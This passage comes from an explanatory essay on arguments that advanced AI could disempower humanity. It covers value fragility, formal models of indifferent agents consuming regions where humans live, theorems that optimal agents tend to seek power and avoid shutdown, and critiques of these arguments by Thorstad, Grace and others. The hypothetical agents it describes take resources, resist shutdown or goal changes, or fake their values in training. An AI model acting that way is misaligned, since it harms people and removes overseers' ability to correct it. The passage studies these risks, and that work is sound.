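Goals also may not be selected at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to those of creationists, who count the possible forms of a protein, note that very few of them work, and conclude that nature could never have found one by chance. Their count may be correct, but evolution doesn't draw proteins at random from all the possible forms. Whether AI training resembles such a draw is a separate, empirical question, which a later section covers.

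### "Value is Fragile"

The best-known argument that few outcomes are acceptable concerns goals nearly the same as ours, not random ones. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, which first appeared on 29 January 2009 according to *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals shapes it.

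Yudkowsky argues for this by leaving out one component of human value at a time. Imagine a mind that has everything we care about except our dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Now imagine one that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't need them to be about anything real. It would feel as if it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In his last example, an agent makes genuine discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. (He isn't sure that this one is possible.)

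He expects many readers to find this narrow-minded and to say that a civilisation of very alien beings could be worth having. He agrees that it could, but replies that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't share. He claims that more than one possible omission is fatal, but not that all of them are.

The Alignment Forum entry compares fragility to dialling a phone number. If you get nine out of ten digits right, you don't reach somebody who is 90 per cent similar to your friend. The switch world works the same way because I stipulated that humans need all ten of their switches on. If any eight were enough, 56 of the 1,024 settings of those switches would allow for humans instead of one, and the share of human states would rise from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. The 1 in 1,024 figure is therefore not evidence of fragility, since it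 results from assuming a kind of fragility.

Yudkowsky's thesis, though, is about whether the future has worth, while the argument in this reference is about whether humans survive. The Alignment Forum entry describes the future without novelty as one full of individuals replaying a single optimal experience forever. Most people would consider that future terrible, but it still has individuals in it.

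Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, separate the question of whether humans survive from the question of how good the future is. They assume that humanity survives and ask how many of the resulting futures would achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one. They conclude that probably only a narrow range would. They argue that even a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with hardly any suffering could have lost most of its potential value, for example because it is far too small or because its inhabitants are wrong about what makes a life go well.

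They suggest examining fragility by treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If one is 0, the product is 0 whatever the others score, as in Yudkowsky's examples. If all ten are 0.9, the product is only 0.35, but if all ten are 0.99, it is 0.90, a small loss. With a hundred factors at 0.99, it falls to 0.37. Whether small errors are disastrous therefore depends on how small they are and how many ways there are to make them, and we can't learn either from examples that remove a whole component.

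Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes much the same objection. She thinks Yudkowsky has shown that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", but that this doesn't imply much about smaller errors. By the same argument, human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods had changed.

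She adds that people's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, so an AI whose values differed from yours by a similar amount would be no worse for you than a future run by other humans. The outcome then depends on whether training gets an AI's values close enough, and nobody knows how close that is. She does allow that if a system learned to fake the intended values during training, its real values could be almost anything.

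In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace point by point. They argue that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the x-risk argument avoids them, and they think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

I find the analogy with faces persuasive against the claim that any error is fatal, but "close" needs a measure, just as "most" does. Two sets of values that seem almost identical to us might be far apart in the terms an AI uses to represent them. Producing a typical face is also different from searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers search without restriction for the image that most strongly activates some part of a neural network, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns, even if the network recognises ordinary pictures very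 well. An AI that has learned human values about as well as image generators have learned faces might act sensibly in ordinary situations and still go badly wrong if it searched through every possible future for the one with the highest score.

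## Why would an indifferent agent not leave humans alone?

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out when an agent that doesn't care about a place will still take resources from it. The mathematics is simple, and they expect anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious to find their theorems trivial. The model is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions the conclusion requires.

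The theorems also show that we can say something about a superintelligence without predicting its plan, though some people think it would be too unpredictable for that. You can predict that a chess program much better than you will win, even if you can't predict its next move. In the same way, the theorems describe only something that the agent's best plans have in common, not the plan itself.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

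The universe in the model consists of n regions. Each region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent's action there determines the region's next state. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions at every step. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent assigns to it, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy and matter, technologies that make new actions possible, and whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

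The process ends when the agent halts everywhere. Its utility is then a sum with one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the final states of the regions, and earlier events don't affect U. The agent chooses a strategy with the highest U among those it has the resources to carry out.

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same number for every state the region could be in. If humans live in region i, this is a strong version of P2, because the agent is indifferent to everything in the region, not just the people.

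Even so, the agent may have a use for the region. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and also produces something extra. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that requires the agent to put in nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which cost a lot of energy to make but pay it back later. (Their formal definition is stricter than this, since every single step has to return what it used. Solar panels qualify only if one step is long enough to include the payback.)

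### The three theorems

Suppose the agent has a best strategy, and a region to which it is indifferent contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy doesn't use in other regions. By Theorem 1, at least one best strategy then takes resources from the region. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. This changes nothing in the other regions, and the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in this one, so the new strategy is exactly as good as the old one. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, whatever the agent's goal.

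Theorem 1 gives the agent permission to take things but no reason to. Theorem 2 supplies the reason. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions if it takes nothing from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for some strategy b in the other regions, and that

U(b) > u

Then every best strategy takes resources from region i. To see why, let c be the constant utility of region i. If the agent takes the lunch and follows b, it gets U(b) + c. If it takes nothing, it gets at most u + c, which is less.

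Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about region i, up to a point. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best possible state and its worst. If

U(b) > u + Δ

then every best strategy still takes resources from the region. The proof assumes the worst about taking them. Even if it leaves the region in its worst state, and the region would otherwise have ended up in its best, the agent loses only Δ there and gains more than Δ elsewhere.

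Concern for a region can therefore protect it from such an agent only if the concern is at least as large as the gain from taking the region's resources. An agent can fail this condition because the concern, Δ, is too small or because the gain, U(b) − u, is too large. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes similar failures. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", an agent could achieve so much of something else that it outweighs the harm to people.

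The theorems are weaker than they may sound, because "takes resources from the region" could mean taking very little. An agent that put one solar panel in a desert and left everything else alone would satisfy the conclusion of all three. For taking resources to kill people, the agent has to want so much that it takes something they can't live without.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which produces one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

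Suppose a world has two regions of four bits each. The first region starts at 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. Humans live in the second region, which starts at 1111, and each 1 there is worth w to the agent.

If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to get its energy from the region it values. It burns two of the 0s and uses the energy to turn the other two into 1s, so it ends up with XX11, which has two 1s. If it burns the whole human region instead, it gets four units of energy and can turn 0000 into 1111. It can also burn only part of the human region:

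| Human bits burned | 1s in the valued region | Total utility | If w = 0.4 | If w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4w | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3w | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + w | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The agent burns all four human bits when w is below one half and none when w is above it. At exactly one half, burning none, two or four gives the same utility. In Theorem 3, u is 2, U(b) is 4 and Δ is 4w, so the condition is 4 > 2 + 4w, which gives the same threshold.

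An indifferent agent, with w = 0, destroys the human region here because it needs four more 1s and that region has exactly four bits to burn. If the valued region instead starts at 1110, the agent can complete it by burning one human bit and has no use for the other three. Theorem 2 still applies, since 4 is more than the 3 the agent could get without the human region, but three quarters of that region can survive. If the valued region starts at 1111, the agent gains nothing by burning any bits. Theorem 1 still applies, because burning the human region wouldn't make the agent worse off, but leaving it alone wouldn't either.

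In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, every best strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region the agent is indifferent to if each region has m bits and the other regions together start with at least m 0s. So the agent's unmet wants have to be large compared with what the human region contains for this to happen there. That is easy to believe of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but harder to believe of one that wants 32.

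### An agent that does care

In this example, a weight above one half protects the human region completely, but only because the agent likes 1s and the region is already all 1s. Suppose instead that the region starts at 1100 and the people who live there want it to stay that way.

When w is 0.6, the agent burns the two 0s for energy and leaves 11XX. When w is 2, it cares about the human region more than any other, so it burns three bits of its other region and uses two of the three units of energy to turn 1100 into 1111. The agent changes 1100 at any positive weight, because it could always burn one 0 and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

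Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the main lesson of the Bit Universe model to be that an agent consumes any region it doesn't care about to serve its other goals, and reshapes any region it does care about to suit its own values. They argue that either outcome is unlikely to satisfy human preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. But the model doesn't establish that independence, since it takes the agent's utility function as given and allows that function to resemble what people want.

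The example does show that how much an agent cares about people is separate from what it wants for them. A large w keeps the agent from burning the region for fuel, but it doesn't protect people from an agent with strong views about how they should live. People might well survive under such an agent, in which case the outcome could be awful but would not be the extinction that the argument predicts.

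### Plenty of energy elsewhere

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) sees no reason for violence between humans and AIs because they don't need the same places. Humans can live only in "a thin spherical shell of oxygen around a small planet", while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects them to leave the Earth and not come back, much as most humans left the East African Rift Valley.

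Tipler's comparison to the Rift Valley gives his argument little support. Humans spread across the world without giving up the valley, where millions of people still live, farm and generate geothermal power. Tipler also thinks the AIs might take other planets apart, so he doesn't expect them to leave planets intact in general.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent could use the Earth's resources even if it got far more from space. They accept that it might, since it may be easier to cool computers in space or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but the agent can use both the asteroid belt and the Earth. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one has to show that stripping the Earth would take more resources than it would yield.

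They find that implausible. By their figures, each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day, and the living things on an average square metre hold on the order of 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, equal to about ten days of sunlight. Humans have extracted a surplus from the Earth without being superintelligent.

But these amounts are tiny compared with what is available in space. The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, which at 10⁷ joules per square metre per day receives roughly one part in 20 billion of the Sun's output. An agent that already collected most of the Sun's energy would gain almost nothing by adding the Earth's land. A literal maximiser would take it anyway, since almost nothing is still more than nothing. With any cost or concern larger than that, the answer could be different. (How small a concern would be enough in practice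 is a question for a later section.)

In the model, the agent also has no reason to hurry. Resources it uses on the Earth at one step aren't available elsewhere during that step, so work on the Earth can delay other work. But only the final state counts, so a delay doesn't matter in itself, and the agent can come back for the Earth later. A real agent might lose something by waiting, and a machine sent to strip a forest couldn't also be building collectors near the Sun. While machines were scarce, the abundance of resources elsewhere would be a reason to leave the forest for later. That reason would disappear once the agent had more machines than it could use in space.

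But the agent would presumably start on Earth. In the model, it may need certain resources before it can act in a distant region, and the first of those would have to come from Earth. This makes the early period more dangerous than Tipler's picture suggests, although a space programme would need far less than the whole biosphere. The model also allows the agent to trade with humans, but only while trade brings in more than force would, which depends on how powerful the agent is.

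### What happens to things the goal leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world into places, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, divide it into attributes that people care about, such as health or free time. They ask what happens when somebody gives a machine a goal that includes only some of these attributes.

In their model, a state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and people always prefer higher numbers. The machine's goal includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The attributes compete for limited resources, represented by the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. The function C rises whenever any attribute rises, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.

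They prove that if the machine keeps improving the world by its own standard until the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal does include, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

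The proof doesn't require the machine to dislike the attributes missing from its goal. It is enough that having more of them means having less of the attributes it maximises. But pushing the missing attributes to their lowest possible values may do only limited harm, as one of the paper's examples shows. A company runs a system that recommends content, and cares about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none of them can fall below 0, and that all four start at 5, so the total is 20. If the company tells the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, both rise to about 7.1, diversity and well-being fall to 0, and the total drops to about 14.

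Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions for the loss to have no limit. The first is that the minimum value of at least one missing attribute is low enough that things can get very bad before the attribute reaches it. The second is that, for any level of utility u, the set of feasible states that people value at u or more is compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.

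The second requirement for the loss to grow without limit is that the trade gets worse as it continues. Typically this happens because each extra unit of a plentiful thing is worth less or takes more resources to produce, while each further loss of a scarce thing hurts at least as much as the one before. The paper begins with the example of King Midas, who starved because his wish for gold didn't mention food. The loss wouldn't grow if people cared only about the sum of two attributes, and that sum couldn't exceed 10. A machine that maximises the first attribute could push the second down to −1,000 and raise the first to 1,010, but the total would still be 10, so people would be no worse off.

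Most things people need to live have no substitute. Nothing makes up for a lack of air, just as no amount of gold made up for Midas's lack of food. This model predicts that a machine will remove breathable air if its goal leaves air out and removing it would further that goal. The goal would then harm people by leaving out something they need.

But the prediction assumes that the machine's goal always rewards having more of the attributes it includes, so no amount is ever enough, and that lowering any attribute the goal omits always frees some resources. In the real world, many attributes support each other instead. A factory owner who cares only about output may still want healthy workers, and wouldn't reduce their health to the minimum as long as sick workers made fewer goods. That protection would disappear if robots replaced the workers, so the case for P3 is stronger for a machine that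 no longer needs people.

Including something in a goal that shouldn't be there can also have a large effect, as leaving something out can. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a small reward for an instrumental goal is enough to make an agent stay at that instrumental goal forever instead of going on to the final goal, because reaching the final goal would commit it to a long period without reward afterwards.

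Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think the problem has solutions, at least in theory. If the machine can hold constant every attribute its goal leaves out, then any improvement by its standard is also an improvement by ours. But it is hard to get the machine to do this for a long list of things that nobody has written down. People could also keep updating the goal to include the attributes they currently care about most. This leads to steady improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal. An agent that resisted changes to its goal would violate the last condition.

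### How much the assumptions matter

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the regional model directly. He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity wouldn't treat it well. He compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning without concern for their welfare.

His description of the model differs from the original in that he adds up utility over every time step instead of counting only the final state, and he describes a 0 in the Bit Universe as a bit the agent has spent. If the agent couldn't burn 0s, it would get nothing by leaving the human region alone in the example above, and the threshold for w would be 1 instead of 1/2. But his objections don't depend on these differences.

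He is most interested in Theorem 3, because it applies to agents that do care about people. He thinks it supports the claim that a powerful agent will sometimes move resources from the human region elsewhere. That isn't alarming, since governments and charities do the same. It would be alarming if the agent moved enough to disempower humanity permanently, but he thinks the paper doesn't establish that it will. The theorems support his view, because they show only that the agent takes something.

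Thorstad also objects that the model leaves out the people who design the agent. The weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, and he thinks designers would naturally give the human region a large weight, which he calls "a simple matter". Resources would then flow into that region. This is a good answer to the claim that an agent will burn the human region, but the case of 1100 shows that a large weight isn't enough to give people what they want. The designers would also have to get the agent to value the right states of the region, which is much harder.

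Another of his objections is that the threat may have easy fixes. He suggests several, including bounded utility, risk aversion, rules against certain kinds of action, and extra weight for regions that are worse off. We can test some of these in the Bit Universe:

- *Bounded utility.* This doesn't help by itself, because the model's utilities are already bounded. An indifferent agent in the example can never get more than 4, and it burns the human region to get there. The bound has to be low enough to reach without the human region. If the agent's utility from its own region stopped rising after two 1s, any positive w would protect the humans.
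- *Risk aversion.* The model contains no uncertainty, so a risk-averse agent makes the same choices as any other. Risk aversion might still matter in reality, where an attempt to seize the Earth could fail.
- *Priority for worse-off regions.* Suppose the value of each region is the square root of its number of 1s, with the same weights as before, so that the first few 1s count most. The agent now spares half of the human region once w is above about 0.19, and all of it once w is above about 0.54. The partial protection begins at a much lower weight, but full protection requires a slightly higher one.

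He also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ. In the Bit Universe, burning the human region would then be worth 4γ to an indifferent agent and leaving it alone would be worth about 2, so the agent would spare the region whenever γ was below one half. This works if the agent's estimates are good and its designers can make it follow the rule, but the model can't show whether they could.

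Thorstad also objects that the model describes an agent that is wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't, and he notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. I think these objections are weaker than his others. The agent may understand that people don't want it to burn their region. The model only assumes that this understanding doesn't affect its utility, which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. But Thorstad is right that somebody has to argue that real systems will be like this, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't do.

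They also acknowledge that no real system could find the best of all possible strategies. They think a powerful system that roughly approximates a maximiser would probably strip a region of its resources too, if it could work out how, but they concede that the model can't predict when a limited agent would start to do so. They don't claim that powerful AI is bound to be dangerous. They suggest either avoiding agents that maximise a utility function or giving them the right incentives towards the places where humans live.

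The model assumes that regions are independent, affecting each other only through the agent's resources. This makes the agent look more dangerous than it might be in some ways and less dangerous in others. People in region i can't attack the agent's factories in region j, so the agent never has to consider what it could lose in a fight, but it also never has a reason to disarm them. Waste heat from region j can't reach region i either, whereas in the real world an agent could kill people by heating the planet even if it took nothing from the places where they live.

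## Do most reward functions favour keeping options open?

Suppose an agent has two possible moves. One leads only to end state A, where the agent stays for good. The other lets it choose between end states B and C. There are six ways to rank the three from best to worst. A comes first in two of them, and an agent with either of those rankings takes the first move. In the other four, B or C comes first, so the agent takes the second move.

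The second move does better because it leads to more end states, whatever A, B and C are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned this observation into theorems about a large class of environments. (The theorems described here are from the 2021 version.) They were responding to sceptics who thought that people feared power-seeking machines only because they imagined the machines had human instincts. If the theorems apply, an agent doesn't need such instincts to seek power, because the structure of its environment is enough.

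### Power as average achievable value

The environments are Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent adds up the rewards it collects, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with a low γ cares mostly about the next few steps. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total.

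Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V*(s) be the highest total that an agent starting in state s can expect under some reward function R. The power of s is roughly the average of V*(s) over many reward functions, with two corrections:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

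In the small example, each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in A gets A's reward, which averages 1/2, so the power of A is 1/2. An agent that can choose between B and C takes the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With n end states to choose from, power is n/(n + 1), so the first few options add far more power than later ones. Going from one option to two adds 0.17, while going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005.

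### What "most" means here

The power of a state depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only function in it rewards nothing but shutdown, then shutdown is the most powerful state of all. To get round this, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these versions strictly agree with it as strictly disagree, and if this is true whichever function you start from. (They state the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, which include single functions as a special case.)

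This definition only compares versions of the same goal, so nobody has to decide whether a goal with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 is more probable than one with rewards of 10, 9 and 0. But it counts every version equally, and according to a footnote in the paper, designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

Permuting rewards also reassigns them without regard to what the states are like. If a function gives a world one point per paperclip, nearly all of its permuted versions assign those scores to worlds in no sensible order, so a world with seven paperclips might be worth more than one with eight and less than one with three. These versions resemble the random goals in the world of 20 switches, and the states they rank highest are just as unlikely to contain humans.

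### Two theorems and the off switch

According to the first theorem, a state with at least as many options as another has at least as much power under most permutations, at every discount rate. One state has at least as many options as another if, after you swap the labels of some pairs of states, it lets the agent do everything the other does. For example, if you swap A with B, an agent that has made the second move can do everything an agent in A can do, and can also go to C.

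Under the second theorem, if one move leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of everything the other move makes available, the first move is optimal for most reward functions. This requires that the agent can enter each region only by making the corresponding move now. The theorem holds because swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that makes A the best end state into one that makes B the best. Different functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour B or C as favour A.

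Seeking power isn't always optimal, even though the two theorems sound alike. In one of the paper's small environments, an agent that goes north can settle in any of three places, while one that goes north-east can settle in only two of them. With random rewards, going north leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better move only one time in three, when the agent prefers the place it can't reach by going north-east. If it prefers either of the other two, it does better by going north-east, which is more direct.

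Few environments have the exact symmetries that these theorems need. The paper's result on shutdown applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up. For any given place, most reward functions make it better to end up somewhere else. An agent that has shut down can't go anywhere else, so most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

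Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch him on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most permuted reward functions therefore favour keeping Pac-Man alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score. Similarly, chess programmers have noticed that a program that scores positions at random still plays better the further ahead it searches, because it tends to choose moves that keep more moves available.

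The theorems also imply that optimal policies can tend to leave things alone. In a room with a vase, they tend not to break it immediately, since that would remove options. An agent that tends to avoid being stuck in the off state also tends to avoid being stuck in any other single state.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system finds the optimal policy in anything as complicated as the world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a weaker condition. They assume the agent's choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and that changing the setting can redirect the choice. A way of choosing is "retargetable" from A to the pair B and C if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours the pair. If n permutations do this without producing the same setting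 twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the pair as favour A. Here n is 2, because you can swap A with B or with C, so four orderings favour the pair and two favour A.

The table shows how often four kinds of agent end up in B or C when the three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each column covers two of the six orderings.

| How the agent chooses | A is worth 10 | A is worth 5 | A is worth 0 |
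|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the worst | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Usually takes the best, with some randomness | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Picks at random among those worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The agent in the last row is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. It favours B or C in two orderings and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favours A. According to the paper's caption, this agent also has a strict preference in two thirds of the orderings, but that is inconsistent with the paper's figures. The tendency to keep options open therefore doesn't depend on P4, the premise that the agent optimises hard.

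But this generality also makes the result less alarming. The theorem also covers an agent that ignores its goal and picks an end state at random, and such an agent lands in B or C two times out of three. "Seeking power" in this sense can just mean that there are more ways to end up with power, even if the agent makes no effort to get it.

An agent that always chooses A, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, and neither is one too incompetent to do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore further will take the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, and go to another room for a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli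 speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable agents will therefore tend to seek power in the real world.

The retargeting has to concern outcomes, though. Suppose an agent in a game has five possible first actions, four of them fatal. If the agent's settings attach value to the actions themselves, four fifths of the possible orderings of those actions rank a fatal one first.

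### From staying on to harming people

None of this shows that the agent harms anyone. A program might avoid shutdown by being too useful to switch off, or by copying itself to a computer that nobody checks. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment," but they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why such agents would disempower others. Their model has only one agent, and any people in it are part of the environment's rules.

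Thorstad, in his 2026 paper, describes the gap as a ladder of three claims:

- *Goal realisation:* certain means, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

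He illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The example is less of a problem for the theorems than for informal versions of the argument. A reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so Thorstad's would already include his scruples. If a move is uniquely optimal under that function, an optimal agent makes it. The theorems therefore establish goal pursuit, at least for agents whose goals are like permuted reward functions. They don't establish the third claim, because they don't show how much power an agent would seek or what it would sacrifice. Even the third claim doesn't imply extinction, since disempowered people could still be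 alive.

#### Premise shifting

Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues argue for the wrong premise. He reads their result as saying that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist attempts to shut it down. That helps to explain why we couldn't stop such an agent, but not why its goals would be so harmful. He adds that their notion of power doesn't explain the harm either, because an agent could seek a better position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

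The theorems are worrying because they don't assume that the agent wants anything harmful. An agent with a harmless goal, like the coffee-fetching robot, can have a reason to interfere with anyone who might switch it off. An agent that favours keeping its options open would plausibly also seek resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals.

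Still, Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove. An agent can often protect itself without disempowering everybody, and we can't infer from its interest in resources how many it will take. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. The vase example supports this. Whether removing people would leave more options open depends on the environment, which the theorems take as given.

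#### Dreamland

Thorstad next supposes that designers replace the single off state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and it can move freely between states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there.

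The same change reverses the result of the small example. If eight dream states replace A, while B and C stay the same, there are ten end states. One of the eight comes first in 80 per cent of the orderings, so most orderings now favour the first move.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the threat has an easy fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent wants, and we can't infer much about shutdown from "off" being only one state.

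The easy fix probably wouldn't work, because a real Dreamland would have to run on a computer, which would be a small part of a world with far more possible states. Defenders of the theorems can also accept the second option and argue that the possible states of the outside world differ in ways that are likely to matter for more goals. For example, being able to choose which sheep to count is of little use to someone who wants paperclips, diamonds or digits of pi.

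That reply is reasonable, but it replaces the count of states with a judgement about which differences matter to likely goals, and the theorems can't provide that judgement. Dreamland therefore works as an objection to the counting, though not as a safety measure. The same problem arose in the switch world, where dividing the inhabited states more finely changed the share that contained humans.

#### Permuted goals

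Thorstad's last objection is that we can't learn how a given agent will behave by permuting its goals. Suppose an agent values being off at 3, the states in one room at 2 and those in another at 1. It will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though most permutations of those values would make it stay on.

Thorstad doubts the reply that the agent was lucky because slightly different training might have given it a permuted goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have swapped those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her means that most permutations of his values favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

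Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if we have no other information, but they acknowledge that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that good reward functions may be hard to specify. One reply to the old lady example is that Thorstad's confidence about his own values rests on long experience of how people turn out, and we have much less experience of how training shapes the goals of very capable machines.

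This objection is the most serious of the three, because it applies even if the list of states is exactly right. The number of permutations that favour staying on is evidence about a particular agent only if the process that produced its goal could easily have produced the other permutations of that goal. The agent could still be unsafe, since a process that isn't random could reliably produce bad goals, but we would have to study the process to find that out.

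### Turner's later view

In May 2023, Turner added a note to a blog post in which he had extended the theorems beyond Markov decision processes. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". One of his reasons was that real policies aren't optimal, a problem that the 2022 paper had already addressed. His more basic reason was that reward functions are not goals. In training, the reward is usually used to update the network that chooses the system's actions, so it is a metric rather than the system's target. The theorems permute only reward functions, not the system's goals.

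In a reply to a critic, Turner conceded that he had been wrong to defend the study of optimal policies, but he still thought the theorems had interesting implications for utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

If a trained system has such a utility function, we can ask how many of its permutations would favour keeping options open. To conclude anything about "most" trained systems, we would also need to know how changes in the reward affect the goals systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Even if they are right, swapping two rewards in training wouldn't necessarily swap the two corresponding outcomes in the system's goal.

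## What would an agent with randomly chosen goals do?

Philosophers have also asked what most goals would lead to, using decision theory, which is more general, instead of reward functions. Gallow (*Instrumental Divergence*, 2024) and Christian Tarsney (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*) both imagine a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen final desires and work out which choices it is likely to make. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney concludes that it contains an element of truth.

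### Random desires

Gallow calls his agent Sia. A function D represents Sia's desires by giving every possible world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia. A world here includes all of space and history, so it is more than a world-state. The function also covers worlds in which Sia dies early or never exists, so Sia can want to die.

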